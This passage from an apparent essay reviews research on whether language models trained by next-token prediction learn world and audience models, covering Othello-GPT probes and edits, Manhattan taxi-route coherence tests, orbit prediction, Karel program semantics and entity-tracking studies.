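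The third premise has the same limits as any argument from predictive value. Andreas also notes that models often infer the wrong hidden variables when they have no labels for them.

The step to the conclusion is the weakest because it moves from the effect that authors expect to the effect that occurs, which people often predict poorly. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which campaign professionals and members of the public predicted the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. The professionals did no better than the public, and according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, neither group did much better than chance. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, however, forecasts of the effects of seven public-health messages correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate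 than laypeople, although every group overestimated the effects.

Authors also learn from experience. A copywriter whose letters fail may change her beliefs, and her later letters then carry some information about actual readers. That information is indirect and limited to what authors have learned. Most texts do not record how readers responded. Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver distinguished conveying a meaning from producing the desired conduct in the receiver. Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Content And Behavior Models To Understand, Simulate, And Optimize Content*, point out that training corpora generally omit information about the receiver's conduct, such as whether anyone opened an e-mail or how long they spent reading it.

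### Two sales letters

Two letters advertising the same garden shed could be equally typical of their genre and get the same probability from a perfect predictor, even if one sold 400 sheds and the other sold none. If no text mentions the sales, swapping the results would leave every token in the corpus unchanged, and so the trained network would be the same. The network can learn from these letters how people write about sheds and what the writers thought would appeal to buyers, but not which one sold sheds.

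The model might work this out from other texts, such as customers' complaints or research on advertising. Success can also affect the text it learns from if people reprint the letters that sell, but then the two letters are no longer equally probable. The thought experiment only rules out learning this from the letters themselves.

A real example comes from the publisher Upworthy, which between 2013 and 2015 showed random groups of readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used 17,681 of these tests. GPT-4 picked the best headline in 38% to 40% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing, and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. People asked to choose between two headlines with clearly different results did not do significantly better than chance either.

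Later models do better, but training on clicks still makes a large difference. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026), who work for a company in this field, tested models on 2,892 pairs of headlines with clear winners. An 8-billion-parameter base model picked the winner 53.7% of the time when asked which headline it would click. After training on the clicks from earlier tests, it picked the winner 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, asked once, scored 72.1%. Headlines with question marks tended to lose, yet the base model favoured them before that training. A model might have remembered the winners, because Upworthy published only those. However, the base model could complete almost none of the headlines word for word, and it recalled winners no more often than losers.

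A model that answers a direct question wrongly may still have relevant information. A probe of the unchanged 8-billion-parameter model, fitted to click data, also beat a classifier that used general-purpose sentence embeddings. Pretraining had apparently supplied useful features, but connecting them to what readers do required click data. Reactions also depend on facts outside the message. When Jung and An predicted clicks on news articles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did about as well as the trained model once both had the reader's history. No model that saw only text predicted how long people watched short videos much better than chance.

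### A forum post and its reply

Suppose each document contains a forum post followed by a reply. Whoever wrote the reply had read the post, so the same person is the actual reader of the first text and the author of the second. Andreas's argument now covers a reader's response. To predict the reply well, a model has to represent what this person believed beforehand and how the post affected them, unless a shortcut predicts it just as well. A perfect predictor would learn the probability of every possible reply to every post that people write.

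A next-token predictor would learn nothing from the people who stayed silent. If 1,000 people read a post and ten reply, eight of them with objections, the predictor assigns an 80% probability to a reply being an objection. The thread would be the same whether 300 of the silent readers changed their minds or none did. Even the reply "You've convinced me" doesn't prove a change of mind, since people can be polite or sarcastic, though later posts by the same person may reveal what they thought. The predictor has an actual-reader model, but only of what people who reply will write.

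### A negotiation and its outcome

Complete negotiations offer more information, because each message shows how one side reacted to the last and the final line records the outcome. Suppose the documents are written negotiations over used cars, each ending with the agreed price or with no deal. The buyer's limit is a hidden variable that affects many later tokens, so a perfect predictor would estimate it and revise the estimate after every offer. It could also give the probability of a deal after each possible next message. As with the lamp, a short program could then choose the message with the best predicted result.

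Such a program can still choose badly. Suppose half of all buyers urgently need a car, and sellers find out which ones by phone before negotiating in writing. They write "final offer" only to urgent buyers, who accept it 90% of the time. Other buyers would accept it 30% of the time, and nothing else in the text distinguishes the two groups. A perfect predictor gives a 90% chance of a deal after "final offer", but a seller who skips the phone call and uses the phrase on everyone will close only 60% of deals. To choose well, the program must predict how buyers respond when it picks the phrase itself, but the transcripts only show how they respond when sellers pick it based on the phone call.

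Random assignment solves this problem, as in the Upworthy tests, where nobody's private knowledge decided who saw which headline. But it doesn't help with messages that nobody has ever sent. If no seller in the data offers to throw in a bicycle, a predictor can be perfect on every real transcript and still have no basis in those transcripts for predicting how the buyer would respond to that offer.

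### Readers as part of the world

An audience model is a special case of a world model, because readers are part of the world. Suppose the state s in the transition rule p(s′ | s, a) includes what readers know and want, which we can call r, and the action a is a message m. Then the part of the rule that concerns readers is p(r′ | r, m). Not every world model is an audience model, since a model of a lamp and its button contains no readers. Anyone who says that next-token prediction produces audience models but no world models must therefore be using "world" to mean only its non-human part.

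The parts depend on each other to some extent. To predict how a traveller will take the news that the last train has gone, a model needs some information about trains as well as about the traveller's wish to get home. *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (2023) lists world knowledge and a model of other agents' beliefs, desires and intentions as separate requirements for using language in a shared situation, and a system could be much better at one than at the other. The dispute is about which parts of the world a text-trained network models, and how well. A fair comparison is between how readers react to messages and how objects respond to actions. The secretary's picture of her lapsed members should instead be compared with an engineer's beliefs about a bridge, which may not match how the bridge behaves under load.

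## Board positions and street maps learned from move sequences

Board games and street grids are good places to look for world models because a short program can work out the true state after every move, and because the sequences are records of moves rather than messages to a reader. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only on lists of moves from the game Othello. The network became known as Othello-GPT. Three of the researchers, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a learned world model discussed earlier.

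### Othello-GPT

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A game record lists only the squares where the players put their discs, so the vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. No token gives a disc's colour or shows which squares are neighbours, and a disc may change colour several times after the only move that names its square.

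Li and colleagues generated 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random. The network started from random weights and was trained to predict the next move, not to win. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. When tested on games that did open there, this copy had an error rate of 0.02%.

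Random play makes the board very useful for prediction. Suppose 30 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves. A model that assigns equal probability to every empty square has a loss of log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. A model that assigns equal probability to only the legal moves has a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Tracking the discs to identify the legal moves therefore reduces the loss by about 1.6 bits on that move. In cumulative Connect-4, by contrast, tracking the board does not reduce the loss until a column fills up.

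To test whether Othello-GPT tracked the discs, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. The best two-layer neural network probes got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. The untrained network is only a rough guide to what a probe could work out from the list of moves alone, but the gap suggests that training produced most of the information these probes detected.

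The researchers then edited the board position encoded in the network's activations. For example, if a game had left a white disc on E6, they adjusted the activations at the last move in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black and the other squares as before. They repeated this at each later layer because the network otherwise partly restored the original disc from its earlier activations. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N highest-ranked predictions.

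Across 1,000 positions, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Without the edit, it would have made 2.68. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network couldn't have memorised what follows such boards, so this is strong evidence that it used its representation of the discs to predict moves.

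### Mine and theirs

The linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled each disc as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% using the black and white labels.

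Othello's rules treat both players alike, so predicting legal moves requires knowing which discs belong to the player about to move, but not whether that player is black or white. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whether the move number is odd or even. A linear probe can't do that, for the same reason it can't tell whether a lamp is on from a list of presses of its on/off button.

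Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activations at each layer. This edit left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without it, and removing a disc from the represented board left 0.02. They also found a direction that marked the discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting it changed the predicted moves in roughly the expected way, though less reliably. This direction is closer to representing a transition than a map of the current board is, because it marks what the latest move changed.

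The network sometimes seems to find the legal moves before it has computed the full board. From about the middle of the game, it often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole position correctly. A simpler calculation may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the represented board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with about 0.11 errors per position, so the network apparently uses both the board and a simpler calculation.

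### Larger models and human games

The original network was tiny compared with most language models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models that were larger or built differently, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the same games. When trained on all the random games, each model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language didn't help, and often made the models slower to learn the game.

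Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, rather than probing for the discs. The similarity after mapping ranged from about 69% to 97%, which they regard as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That is hard to accept because the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and made illegal predictions on random games 24% to 38% of the time. Models can resemble one another because they share the same incomplete picture of the game, or because they all encode which squares the players have already used. The study shows that next-move prediction works across several model designs, but the evidence that a model represents and uses the discs still comes mainly from the probes and edits on the original one.

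Random games also have no real author. Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks to predict the next character in records of chess games between people. Linear probes could read the board position from the networks' activations, and editing the represented board changed the moves the networks predicted. The activations also contained an estimate of the players' strength, which helps with prediction because a beginner and a master often choose different moves from the same position. A player's strength is a fact about the author of the moves, so a single training objective produced both a model of the board and part of a model of the author.

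Training on human games can therefore be enough for a network to represent the board and use it, but it doesn't guarantee this, since the chess models mentioned earlier represented the board without using it.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Probes and edits don't show whether a network's world model is coherent across histories. Vafa and colleagues tested this on a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, using the compression and distinction scores explained earlier. They took the start and end points of their routes from records of taxi rides in early 2014. They trained the models without the map, on sequences that each gave an origin and a destination, then a list of compass directions such as "north" or "southwest", and finally a token for the end of the trip.

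The researchers built three datasets. One contained the shortest route for each ride. Another contained "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after adding random delays to some streets to mimic traffic. The third contained routes that started at random intersections and took random legal turns. The training objective for all three was next-token prediction.

All the models did very well on the usual tests. Close to 100% of their top predictions for the next turn were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection 91% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of origin-destination pairs it had not seen in training.

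The coherence scores were much worse, except after training on random walks. Vafa and colleagues also tested the two original Othello networks from Li's team, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. The last column of the table gives the share of routes or games that stayed legal to the end when the researchers replaced 10% of the model's moves with randomly chosen legal ones.

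| Training data | Sequences | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | about 0.11 million | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
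| Othello, random legal games | 20 million | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Even rare detours exposed the problem. In one version of the test, Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn that the model considered least likely, while making sure that it could still reach the destination. The model trained on shortest paths then completed only 66% of its routes. An average shortest route has about 38 turns, so roughly 68% of routes would have no detour at all. Since the model completed about the same share, a single detour must usually have made it fail. The model trained on random walks still completed 74% of routes when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns at random.

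That model didn't have a correct map either. About half the time, it failed to treat two routes to the same place alike, though its compression score was perfect when the test used only single-turn continuations. The researchers had it generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and drew the map that these routes implied. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route would otherwise have been impossible. The resulting map had some streets running in directions that contradicted their labels and others that would have needed flyovers across several blocks.

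About 20% of those routes contained an illegal turn. To test whether the messy map could come from occasional random errors by a model that had otherwise learned the streets correctly, Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's errors were not isolated.

### Why purposeful moves hide the rules

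Models recovered street maps and board positions better from random walks and random games than from the routes and games of people pursuing a goal. Experts choose the legal move they think is best, so their moves tend to reveal less about which other moves were legal, even though more thought goes into them.

If a taxi is at an intersection with streets leading north, east and south, but not west, and its destination lies to the northeast, the shortest route continues north or east. South never follows because it would waste time, and west never follows because there is no street, but these trips contain nothing to distinguish the two cases. In random walks, "south" follows a third of the time and "west" never does, so a model directly reduces its loss by learning which streets exist.

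Trips to other destinations do use the street to the south, so a network that combined all the shortest routes could work out most of the map. But it can also lower its loss without combining them, by learning rules that apply only to particular parts of the city or particular destinations. These rules fail once a detour puts the taxi somewhere no sensible route would have taken it. Championship Othello games pose the same problem. Strong players avoid moves that give away a corner, so a terrible legal move can be as absent from the game records as an illegal one.

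Li and colleagues found signs of this difference inside their networks. They edited one square at a time to measure how much each square affected a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, almost all the influence came from the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered as well, presumably because good moves depend on the whole position. The best nonlinear probe also misclassified 9.4% of squares in the championship network, more than five times the rate for the random-game network.

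Recovery is defined only by what a model will generate, which makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. A perfect predictor of shortest routes should give a legal but pointless turn a probability near zero, so it would fail even if it contained a flawless map. The test histories also favour the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues generated them by random walks and kept those in which the model gave every turn a probability above 1%. These objections apply less to detours, because a model with a usable map should be able to continue from any intersection towards the destination. Still, a model trained on random walks has been trained on far more strange routes.

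The amount of data and the model size differed too. There were about 39 times as many tokens of random walks as of shortest paths, and the random-walk model had 1.5 billion parameters instead of 89 million. The noisy shortest paths help to separate these causes. They had 14 times as many tokens as the plain ones, and the model trained on them was as large as the random-walk model, yet its scores were hardly different from those of the plain shortest-path model. More data and a bigger model were therefore not enough on their own. But the random walks still had nearly three times as many tokens as the noisy paths, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the kind of data.

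For Othello, the difference in quantity is much larger, with about 180 random games for every championship game. When Yuan and Søgaard gave their models 20,000 games of each kind, all seven made fewer illegal predictions on championship games than on random ones. GPT-2, for example, was wrong 17.7% of the time on championship games and 26.8% on random ones. Each model was tested on the kind of game it had trained on, and experts keep returning to familiar positions, so this doesn't show that championship games teach the rules better. It does mean that the largest contrast in the table, between compression scores of 0.00 and 0.98, could be partly due to the number of games. Training models on equal numbers of championship and random games, then running the compression and detour tests, would show how much.

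The taxi result is the better evidence that the choice of data matters when the objective stays the same. It bears directly on human text because people write for a purpose, and in that respect their writing is much more like a championship game than a random one.

### One board or many local rules

A network can get a board right without starting from the opening position and updating the board after each move, as a person would. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a research training programme, argues that Othello-GPT instead combines many rules that each cover a small part of the board. When B4 and C4 are occupied and somebody has played on A4, one such rule pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but the rule also fires when one of those discs belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to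 correct the mistake.

The researchers found a similar arrangement in how the network predicts legal moves. There are 1,036 local patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly, with some neurons detecting a single pattern and others a small group of patterns that all permit the same move. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played so far. This is a useful shortcut because corners can't be legal in the first few moves but often are near the end.

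The report calls a bag of independent rules its "best guess" and does not rule out a more compact algorithm elsewhere in the network. Commenters also questioned whether the two explanations are alternatives. One pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves, once compiled and run, also performs a long series of local checks. If these checks were spread across a network that does many things at once, the underlying algorithm would be very hard to see.

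Another reply concerned the network's design. Updating the board one move at a time takes up to 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It can't simply update the finished board from the previous move, because by the layer where that board is ready, the current board should be nearly ready too. Partial guesses that later layers correct may be close to the best such a network can do.

These replies seem right about the definition of a world model, since none of the four tests requires a short algorithm. The network trained on random games had a compression score of 0.98, meaning it treated nearly all pairs of move sequences that led to the same board alike, however many rules that took. The objection does have force for unusual positions, where a rule may fail and nothing corrects it. It also raises the question of whether local rules that are enough to predict moves would help with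 anything else.

### Using the board for another task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested whether networks trained on Othello rely on a model of the board when they learn a new task. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on small datasets in which every board position had a random label, 0 or 1. If a network relies on a model of the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, even when one of them is new to it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and an identical transformer that started the task from random weights scored 0.71, so learning Othello gave no advantage. The pretrained transformer was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

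The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. These boards often contained errors, but they often allowed the same legal moves as the correct boards. The researchers concluded that the networks had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move. This is compatible with the high accuracy of the earlier probes, which was measured per square rather than per board. If a probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly and its errors are independent, it still gets at least one of the 64 squares wrong on nearly a quarter of boards.

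Such errors can survive because the loss measures only how well the network predicts each next token. A disc that doesn't affect any legal move now doesn't help predict the next token, though it may matter ten moves later, so tracking it helps the network only to the extent that it improves those later predictions.

### Orbits without gravity

The same researchers tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions of their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that falls with the square of the distance, and the same law also applied to many other problems.

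Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun, about 20 billion tokens in all, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers implied.

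The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. Three of the five formulas didn't include the distance between the planet and the sun. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time. They interpret this to mean that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb for different parts of the data.

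Training a network to predict orbits does little to favor Newton's laws over Kepler's, because fitting an ellipse to enough of an orbit and continuing it gives equally good predictions without any notion of force. The data may also lack some of what the force depends on. A light planet's mass has practically no effect on its own orbit, so two planets of different masses can follow the same path while the sun pulls on them with different forces. This doesn't fully explain the network's failure to recover the force, because each planet's mass is constant and its predicted force should still have varied correctly with distance. But it does make the force harder to recover than the near-perfect orbit predictions suggest.

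*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the earlier study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so the network had to learn the geometry of space from scratch. It only partly succeeded. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an R² of about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. The network therefore couldn't measure distances accurately enough to find a law that depends on them.

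In small experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins used to tokenize positions required a little over twice as much data to learn an equally good map of space. They therefore dropped the tokens and had the network predict coordinates as continuous numbers. Small errors then built up as the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, but adding noise to its input positions during training largely fixed this. The resulting model outperformed token-based models at every amount of data they tried, and it learned to fit ellipses.

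Given a long history, the network still fitted a curve to all the earlier positions, as Kepler did, rather than working from forces, as Newton did. To get representations of force, Liu and colleagues also had to limit how far back the network could look. With only the most recent positions, it could no longer fit the curve, and its activations came to represent the gravitational force.

Prediction can therefore lead a transformer to something like Newton's law, despite the original failure. But the researchers who shortened the history knew that two successive positions are enough to determine the next one in Newtonian mechanics. Nobody has an equally simple description of the world that ordinary text is about, and language models train with long histories because distant context usually improves their predictions.

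## World state learned from code and ordinary prose

A game record omits the board but lists every move that changes it. Most writing is much less complete. A recipe may include the step of adding two eggs but not the step of throwing away the shells. Computer code falls between the two because a program lists every command but usually not the state each one produces.

### A robot's position between commands

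Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied Karel, a teaching language whose commands make a robot on a grid step forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs and trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch to predict the next token. Each training text showed five 8-by-8 grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself, which had six to ten commands. The texts never showed the grids between commands.

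The missing states are useful for prediction. If the robot faces north, has to finish facing east and has one command left, that command must be a right turn. A model that infers this has a prediction loss log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, lower on that command than a model that assigns all five commands equal probability.

After training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Some of these sets came from programs of one to five commands, shorter than any in the training data, so recalling old programs wouldn't have been enough. As the network wrote, Jin and Rinard ran its commands on the starting grids. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They combined the three accuracies into one score, which was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a two-layer neural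 network.

A neural network probe might compute some of the robot's states itself instead of reading them from the activations. Even if the activations held only the starting grids and a list of commands, the probe could learn to run the commands. To test this, the researchers kept the programs and activations but changed what the commands meant. One version swapped left and right turns. Another reassigned every command, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They then worked out the robot's states under the new meanings and trained new probes to read them. If the activations held only the grids and commands, the new probes should be about as accurate as the original ones.

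| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The scores were always lower with the new meanings, which is evidence that the network represents something about the robot's real state, but it is hard to tell how much. The two-layer probe lost only about six points when every command had a new meaning, so its 82.3% would be weak evidence without the control. A probe can convert the robot's real path into its mirror image fairly easily, so swapping left and right should cause only a small drop even if the network tracks the robot well. When every command has a new meaning, four of the five turn the robot, compared with two originally, so the robot's direction may simply be harder to predict.

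The network learned to write correct programs late in training. In the first half, its output was repetitive, and at one point it wrote nine "pick up marker" commands whatever the grids showed. Its programs then became more varied, but only about 25% were correct three-quarters of the way through training. That share rose to over 90% in the last quarter. Over the second half of training, the probe scores rose closely with the share of correct programs.

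The probes had also scored well at times during the repetitive phase, because a robot that always does the same thing is easy to predict. The control probes, trained on the swapped meanings, did equally well then, so those high scores were false positives. However, Jin and Rinard changed only the labels that the probes had to learn, and never edited the activations to see whether the network would write a different program. Their results show that some of the robot's state can be recovered from the activations, but the evidence that the network uses it is only correlational.

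### Seven boxes and the effect of code

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, devised a similar test in English. The text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes changes, such as moving a map from Box 6 to Box 2. The model has to complete a statement of what each box contains. Of the models they tried without further training, only those in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series could do this. They suspected the reason was that those models had trained on a lot of code.

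OpenAI had published too little about its models to confirm this, so Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared open models with versions that their developers had trained further on code. They scored boxes whose contents changed separately from boxes whose contents didn't, because a model can get the unchanged ones right by copying the first sentence. The original Llama 7B gave the correct contents for 98% of the unchanged boxes and 4% of the changed ones.

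On boxes that had changed, extra code training clearly improved accuracy for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and for DeepSeek at 7 billion. The gains were small for Gemma and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Neither version of that Llama 2 model beat a baseline that picked at random from the objects mentioned with the box. Extra training on mathematics made little difference. For example, it raised the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama's accuracy on changed boxes only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

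Kim and Schuster's explanation is that correct code depends on keeping track of variables. A program might set a counter to 3, add 2 to it forty lines later, and end with a test that the counter equals 5. To predict that "5", a model has to combine the two earlier lines. By contrast, a story about a woman who has three apples and buys two more may never mention the total.

Both versions of each model learned by next-token prediction, so the comparison suggests that poor tracking comes at least partly from the data rather than the objective. But the versions trained on code also had more training overall, with 500 billion extra tokens for Code Llama and 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder. The researchers had no models trained on the same amount of additional prose. The mathematics results can't show whether code or extra training made the difference, because some of the mathematical datasets were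 far smaller and the largest was used on a model that had already trained on code. The boxes test also resembles a program, with numbered containers and one command per sentence. Training on code may therefore have improved the models' handling of this format as well as, or instead of, their ability to track objects in general.

### Stories about tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested models on short stories, a more natural format. In one story, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The hardest stories have four objects and four containers. Small models often answer questions badly even when they have the relevant information, so the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations,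 one where the character later takes the object from the right container and one where she takes it from a wrong one.

Accuracy in the Pythia family of open models rose from 53.5%, close to chance, at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter version did about as well as people, who averaged 79.3%. People made more mistakes as the stories became more complicated, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, made almost none at any level of complexity. Replacing the objects with invented words or absurd ones, such as volcanoes, changed accuracy by no more than three points, so the models were not just guessing from where people usually keep things.

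In every example story that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the right answer is the last container named in the last sentence that mentions the object, so a model could find it with that rule, without updating anything. The boxes test is harder in this respect because it requires a list of everything in a box, so a model has to gather objects from several sentences and leave out any that have been removed. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, whereas a transformer has the whole text available as it computes its answer.

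The study weakens the claim that tracking requires billions of parameters and specialised training on code, but it can't show that prose alone is enough. As Drożdż and Heilbron point out, the training data of both open model families included some code. A decisive experiment would be to train two models from scratch on the same number of tokens, one with code and one without, and test both on stories and boxes.

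The researchers also compared OLMo 2 models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning raised accuracy on direct questions by up to 52 percentage points but didn't improve the models' choices between continuations, and it lowered the smallest model's score on that task from 88.5% to 78.0%. In this case, post-training seems to have improved the models' ability to answer questions about the objects but not their ability to track them.

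### Searching the text instead of updating a state

A model might keep track of what is in every box as it reads, or it might search the earlier text once it is asked about a particular box. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second method in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They trained probes on the activations at the last word before the answer, such as the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". In the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, probes trained to identify which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned (chance was about 12%). Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in Box 1 were right almost 90% of the time (chance was about 50%).

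The model also didn't appear to work through the changes to Box 1 one at a time. If it had, probes should have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but they didn't. Transformers can learn such a procedure. Tang and colleagues cite small models that other researchers fine-tuned to combine a series of rearrangements layer by layer, but suspect that the procedure is less necessary for ordinary models because the text names each object whenever it moves.

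Representing the whole board was more useful for Othello-GPT's predictions, because any square might affect which moves were legal next. In a story about boxes, the contents of Box 4 don't affect the next word until the story mentions Box 4. A transformer can look back at the relevant sentences at that point, so not keeping track of the boxes' contents before then doesn't increase its loss.

This method has a weakness when objects leave a box. Tang and colleagues found that when an object is removed from a box, the models mark the word for that object, which makes the object less likely to appear in later answers about any box. This usually gave the right answer in the original test because the test never had two objects of the same kind.

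The researchers therefore wrote cases in which it should fail. Suppose Box 0 contains a pill, Box 3 contains a jar and another pill, and somebody removes the pill from Box 0. Code Llama wrongly left the pill out of Box 3 in 56% of these cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did so in 27%. When somebody removed an object and then put it into a different box, Code Llama was wrong in 62% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 1%. In a third test, the text said that somebody removed a hat from a box that had never contained it, and Code Llama then left the hat out of its real box 84% of the time. That result is less damaging, since a human reader might also suspect the writer had got the box number wrong.

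Erasing the mark from the activations restored the missing pill in nearly three-quarters of the failures, so the models were using the mark. The activations at the box number also contained more precise information about which object had left which box, but erasing that information didn't bring removed objects back. Code Llama therefore had a recoverable representation of the right fact but relied on a cruder one. In the pill case, the model is also inconsistent across histories, because it describes Box 3 differently than in a story where Box 0 was empty from the start, even though Box 3 has the same contents in both.

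Code Llama and Llama 3.1 are now old models, and the larger one made fewer of these mistakes in all three tests. Models can also avoid some of the difficulty by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Tang and colleagues suggest this helps because it divides a long series of changes into shorter ones.

### Coordinates and dates

Encyclopedias and news articles repeatedly connect the names of places, people and events. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether models turn these connections into a map and a timeline. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Llama 2 models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City. They also trained probes to predict the death years of historical figures,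 the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines.

With the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes had an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for death years and 0.75 for headlines, but only 0.36 for locations in New York, many of them obscure. More flexible probes did hardly any better. Some of the score may come from the spelling of the names. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) examines this possibility by comparing probe results with what the input text alone can predict.

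Gurnee and Tegmark raise another possible explanation, that the model represents only which country a place belongs to. The probe could then learn each country's location from its own training labels and put every French town in the middle of France, and most of its predictions would be roughly right. They therefore trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put the country in the right direction relative to other places but not in its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography, since it might still represent regions that cross national borders.

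Some evidence suggests that models use this information. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed one neuron at different values, the smallest Llama 2 model changed its predictions of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. Switching off another neuron made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes.

Gurnee and Tegmark say that these representations are not "a dynamic causal world model". Lisbon's coordinates stay the same throughout almost any text, so a model can learn them once and never update them. If a ship sails west from Lisbon for two days, its position depends on where Lisbon is and on how sailing changes the ship's position. The probes tested only knowledge of fixed facts like Lisbon's location, which could supply part of a world model's state but none of its transitions.

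### What each kind of text writes down

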